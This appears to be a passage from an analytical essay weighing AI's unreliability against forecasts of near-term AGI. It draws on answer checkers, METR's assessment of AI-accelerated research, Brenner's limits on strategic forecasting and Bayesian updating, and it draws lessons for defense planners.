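| None | 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 98% |
| 1 in 100 | 84% |
| 1 in 20 | 51% |
| All (no checker) | 5% |

Making more attempts raises the chance that the checker will accept some answer, but not the chance that the accepted answer is right, because wrong answers greatly outnumber right ones. Most alarms about contraband ships are false for the same reason, since ships without contraband greatly outnumber ships carrying it.

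Real attempts are not fully independent either. If the 5% average comes from a 10% chance on half of the problems and no chance on the rest, 100 attempts will solve nearly all of the first half and none of the second, because a checker can only find an answer that the model is able to produce. The overall success rate would then be about 50%.

Mathematics has nearly perfect checkers. In a language such as Lean, an author writes a proof as a kind of computer program, and a small piece of trusted software tests every step against the rules of logic. It rejects false steps, however plausible they sound and however the proof was found. People still have to make sure that the formal statement matches what they meant. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof used this method to solve three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, searching for up to three days on some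 of them. Most of what such a system tries is useless, but this does no harm because the checker rejects the proofs that fail.

Mathematics has since become the clearest example of great ability alongside persistent errors. In November 2026, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Models that year still got ordinary facts wrong. A skeptic who had concluded from these errors that AI was far from major discoveries would have been badly wrong.

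Checkers also matter during training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens whatever led to success, so a program must be able to recognize success. According to Newsroom America's summary of an *MIT Technology Review* article, this kind of training has brought progress in coding and mathematics. Developers find it harder to use when nobody can say exactly what counts as success, or when success takes a long time to judge, as it does when a scientist decides what to study next. Models therefore often learn to avoid errors fastest in the jobs where people can filter those errors out.

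### Unreliable agents that speed up AI research

According to Kahn's *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key* (2026), the Riemann proof and a METR report on AI speeding up AI research both alarmed many people in the industry. The report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is more directly relevant to timelines than the proof, because AI research is the work that would produce AGI.

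*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes an 11-week assessment in which METR studied internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. That estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and falls to 1.4 times when the data include other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. It also disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the conclusion.

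The coding agents behind this kind of speedup are far from reliable. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents finished only 46% of the tasks that would take its researchers two to four hours. They can still save time if checking is quick. Suppose a task takes a person t hours, an agent succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, and checking an attempt takes c hours. The person expects to check 1/p attempts before finding a good one, so using the agent saves time when

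c/p < t, or c < p · t

If the agent succeeds 46% of the time on a three-hour task, it saves time as long as checking each attempt takes less than about 1.4 hours. If checking takes 15 minutes, a researcher who keeps retrying until one attempt succeeds spends about 33 minutes on average instead of three hours. Much AI research can be checked quickly, since code either runs or crashes and a training run soon produces a score. But computing costs limit how often people can retry. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that researchers can run up bills of up to $23,000 a day for coding agents.

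Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, tried to work out how much AI must be helping Anthropic's researchers. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment and writes only for herself. Capability grows through better software and through more computing power for training. If software normally supplies a share s of that growth, and faster software progress alone doubles the total, the pace of software progress must rise by a factor of

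1 + 1/s

which is 3 if s is one half and 2.5 if s is two thirds. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labor and experiments matter equally, the pace of discovery is proportional to the square root of labor times computing power. Labor must then become 2² to 3², or 4 to 9, times as productive. Ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra settles on roughly 10. Anthropic's staff have informally reported a factor of about 12.

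This figure depends heavily on its assumptions. If labor counted for two thirds of discovery instead of half, a factor of 2.8 to 5.2 would be enough before the adjustment for harder ideas. Cotra's claim that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year depends on the acceleration reinforcing itself without meeting an obstacle. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR observed no bottlenecks but that Anthropic redacted the analysis of several possible ones. Anthropic was more careful in its amended securities filing of November 10, where it said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress based on what it expected from future models, not what it had observed in current ones.

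Even the low estimates weaken the timeline claim. People now use AI to help fix AI's faults, so skeptics can't assume that the work will continue at its old pace. Forecasters who follow the field closely were also surprised. According to Mowshowitz, METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

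OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The company has an interest in sounding confident. It also wrote that people still set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue, so the agents' human supervisors are checking the parts of research that no program can grade.

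### Work that nobody can check quickly

Strategy has no such checker. A government can't run the same crisis 100 times and keep the best outcome, and a policy that kept the peace for ten years may have been wise or lucky. So repeated attempts and ordinary reinforcement learning can't improve strategic advice the way they have improved AI's mathematics. A war game supplies a score, but a model trained to maximize it learns the designer's rules, which may not match how war works.

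This is the best remaining support for long timelines, because AGI by definition includes tasks like these. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who studies AI policy at Georgetown University, has argued that AI's abilities may stay uneven as they grow. If she is right, AGI will arrive only when the slowest abilities catch up, but AI may transform mathematics, programming and perhaps cyberwarfare years earlier. A defense planner who watches only for AGI could miss the changes that matter most.

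METR's November results are consistent with that view. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and prominent critic of AI hype, told *MIT Technology Review* that the models' weakness on open-ended tasks didn't surprise him. But METR rated newer models better, so the gap isn't fixed. METR's Matt Putz expects that trends on such tasks will remain hard to establish, which would make it harder to predict whether AGI is near or far.

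Forecasters who expect AGI soon often extend trends measured on checkable tasks. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, calculated that the length of task AI can complete was growing about tenfold a year. It took this to suggest a median of three years to AGI, although it expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027. Growth hadn't slowed by November, when Kinniment and colleagues reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months, the same pace. The forecast is weak where it extends the trend from software tasks to every intellectual task, a step no better supported than the skeptics' assumption that the method is stuck.

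Naam disputes that step with data on real work. Besides the 33-fold gap he found between METR-based horizons and OpenAI's own, he estimates a 41-fold gap at Google. The original *AI 2027* scenario, a widely read forecast of very fast progress, is more than 110 times too high by both companies' figures.

The delay this implies depends on how fast AI improves at real work. A gap of 33 to 41 times is a little over five doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, AI's horizons on real work would reach today's extrapolated horizons in 18 or 19 months. At 7.5 months, the slower pace that OpenAI's success rates suggest, it would take a little over three years. Naam's figures are therefore a good reason to add a few years, but not decades, to a forecast based on METR's trend.

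### Why even AGI would make mistakes about the future

In the Lawfare essay *Myth of the AI Oracle*, Joel Brenner (2026) argues that no machine will end intelligence surprises, however capable it becomes. Brenner once led US counterintelligence policy and now lectures at MIT. His first reason is that data can be missing. Before the Cuban missile crisis, the United States sent no U-2 spy planes over Cuba for 38 days because officials disagreed about the danger of the flights. Without photographs, CIA analysts wrongly concluded that the Soviets had placed no offensive missiles there, because the Soviets had never done anything like it. Brenner thinks a system trained only on past events would tend to make the same mistake.

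Better data would not solve the whole problem, because the same situation can develop in several ways, and small measurement errors grow over time, as they do in weather forecasts. Politics is harder to predict than weather because governments react to each other. For example, a government warned of an invasion may prevent it by reinforcing its border, which would make a correct warning look false.

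Suppose the true chance of an invasion, given everything anyone could know, is 30%. The best possible yes-or-no forecast is "no", and it will be wrong three times in ten. A more intelligent forecaster can estimate the 30% more accurately but can't be wrong less often than that. Brenner adds that AGI would have its own biases and would defend its views persuasively, so leaders might be slower to doubt it.

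If Brenner is right, wrong forecasts of war are poor evidence that AGI is far away, since AGI would make them too. His argument does support a claim about readiness, that leaders should never hand strategic decisions to a machine alone. But the human analysts of 1962 had the same limits, so an AI adviser could still improve on them. Brenner wouldn't object to that, since he wants the government to adopt AI as rapidly as possible.

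### Skeptics who rely less on the method

Jon Lindsay puts the probability of AGI by 2027, 2030 or 2041 at approximately zero, but he doesn't base this on error rates. He quotes the philosopher John Haugeland, who wrote in 1979 that the trouble with AI is that "computers don't give a damn." Haugeland was writing about the rule-based programs of his day, and Lindsay thinks the remark still holds for language models. He also distrusts extrapolations like *AI 2027*, which he says look precise but depend on dubious assumptions, and he points out that AI companies and defense contractors profit from talk of AGI.

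Lindsay's warning about incentives is sound, but it is hard to get from his argument about caring to a date for AGI. If AGI means doing the tasks that people do, a machine's indifference matters only where it makes the work worse. It evidently didn't prevent a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. It might matter more in an adviser who has to weigh lives, and Lindsay could reply that his definition of AGI, exceeding humans in all areas, includes such advice. Still, this would more easily justify doubt about one kind of work than near-certainty that AGI won't arrive in the next 15 years.

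Arvind Narayanan and Kapoor instead conclude that unreliability slows adoption. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, as Carchidi summarizes it, they observe that new technologies reach safety-critical work late because testers can't anticipate all the conditions of use. On this view, a laboratory could build AGI years before any air force trusted it with a missile, so slow adoption doesn't show that invention is slow.

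The armed forces have been less patient than this account suggests. The Pentagon, for example, has a 30-day rule for adopting frontier models. Unreliability slows adoption only if institutions insist on reliability before they adopt a system, and they may not insist on it in wartime.

### How far unreliability should move a forecast

Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how much a piece of evidence should change a forecast. Let H be the hypothesis that AGI will arrive within five years and E the evidence. Then

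P(H | E) = P(E | H) · P(H) / [P(E | H) · P(H) + P(E | not H) · P(not H)]

What matters is how much likelier the evidence would be if AGI were far away than if it were near. All the numbers below are illustrative. Suppose a planner starts with a 30% chance of AGI within five years and then learns that current systems are unreliable. If AGI is more than five years away, unreliable systems are what anyone would expect, so the planner gives that a likelihood of 1.0. If AGI is near, they are still very likely, because machines are usually unreliable until late in their development. The planner gives that 0.9. The forecast becomes

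0.9 × 0.3 / (0.9 × 0.3 + 1.0 × 0.7) ≈ 28%

The evidence points in the direction the skeptics say, but it moves the forecast by only two percentage points.

A lack of progress would be much stronger evidence. Suppose that a planner with the same 30% starting point learned instead that reliability had not improved at all in three years. That would be surprising if AGI were near (0.2) and fairly likely if it were far away (0.6), so the forecast would fall to

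0.2 × 0.3 / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.7) = 12.5%

A skeptic who counts stagnation as evidence against early AGI has to count improvement as evidence for it. If stagnation has a probability of 0.2 when AGI is near and 0.6 when it isn't, then improvement has probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4, and seeing it should raise a 30% forecast of early AGI to about 46%.

The actual record shows more improvement than stagnation. Hallucination rates have fallen and leading models have become harder to hijack. But the Princeton study of early 2026 found only small gains in reliability, and GPT-6.2 Astra did no better than its predecessor on Epoch's office-work tasks. A planner might therefore raise the forecast slightly, but by much less than the jump to 46%.

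Here the disagreement about the method becomes a disagreement about the 0.9. Someone who thinks a technology within five years of AGI would probably be reliable already might use 0.5 instead, which lowers the forecast to about 18%. To defend 0.5, a skeptic needs evidence that technologies become reliable early in their development, but the history of self-driving cars suggests that reliability comes late.

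Long lists of AI failures can also mislead people who count each item separately. If ten embarrassing errors were independent and each had a likelihood ratio of 0.9, they would reduce the forecast from 30% to 13%. But a chatbot's invented birthday and its invented legal case have much the same cause, and once a planner knows that models hallucinate, the tenth example adds almost no evidence. New results will also hardly affect a forecast like Lindsay's, because someone who gives AGI a one-in-a-thousand chance would reach only about 1% after seeing evidence ten times more likely if AGI were near than if it were not.

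### What each claim allows a defense planner to do

A planner who accepts the readiness claim for a particular job has good grounds to keep a model out of it, or to allow the model only with a check that works. He can demand tests under the conditions of use and keep enough trained people to do the job without the machine. The claim covers one system in one use, so unfitness for targeting doesn't justify banning AI from translation. Nor does it cover later models, so a refusal based on tests of a 2026 model should come with a date for testing its successors. Otherwise the planner is implicitly predicting that they will be unfit too.

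If the timeline claim were well supported, a planner could go further and sign 20-year contracts that assume human analysts will do today's work, and put off rules for machines that outperform the staff. Evidence that moves a forecast from 30% to 28% can't justify that. Suppose that being unprepared when AGI arrives early would cause a loss L times the cost of preparing. Preparing is worthwhile when the probability of early AGI times L is greater than 1. At 28%, L has to exceed about 3.6, and at 12.5% it has to exceed 8. The loss from being several years behind a rival with AGI could plausibly be far more than eight times the cost of some studies, exercises and draft rules.

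Believing that AGI is near doesn't justify fielding today's models. A drone that can't tell a tank from a bus is still unsafe, even if a better one may exist in 2030. The prospect of rapid improvement is, if anything, a reason for the military to avoid long commitments to one model and to buy systems whose software it can replace and retest.

Planners also need a different standard for an opponent's AI than for their own. An intruder trying to get into a network usually knows at once whether an attempt has worked, so he can use an AI that fails most of the time. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success and he makes 100 independent attempts, he gets in 99.4% of the time, unless the defenders notice the early failures and shut him out. A general who rightly refuses to let such an AI run his air defenses would be wrong to assume that it is too unreliable for an enemy to use against them.
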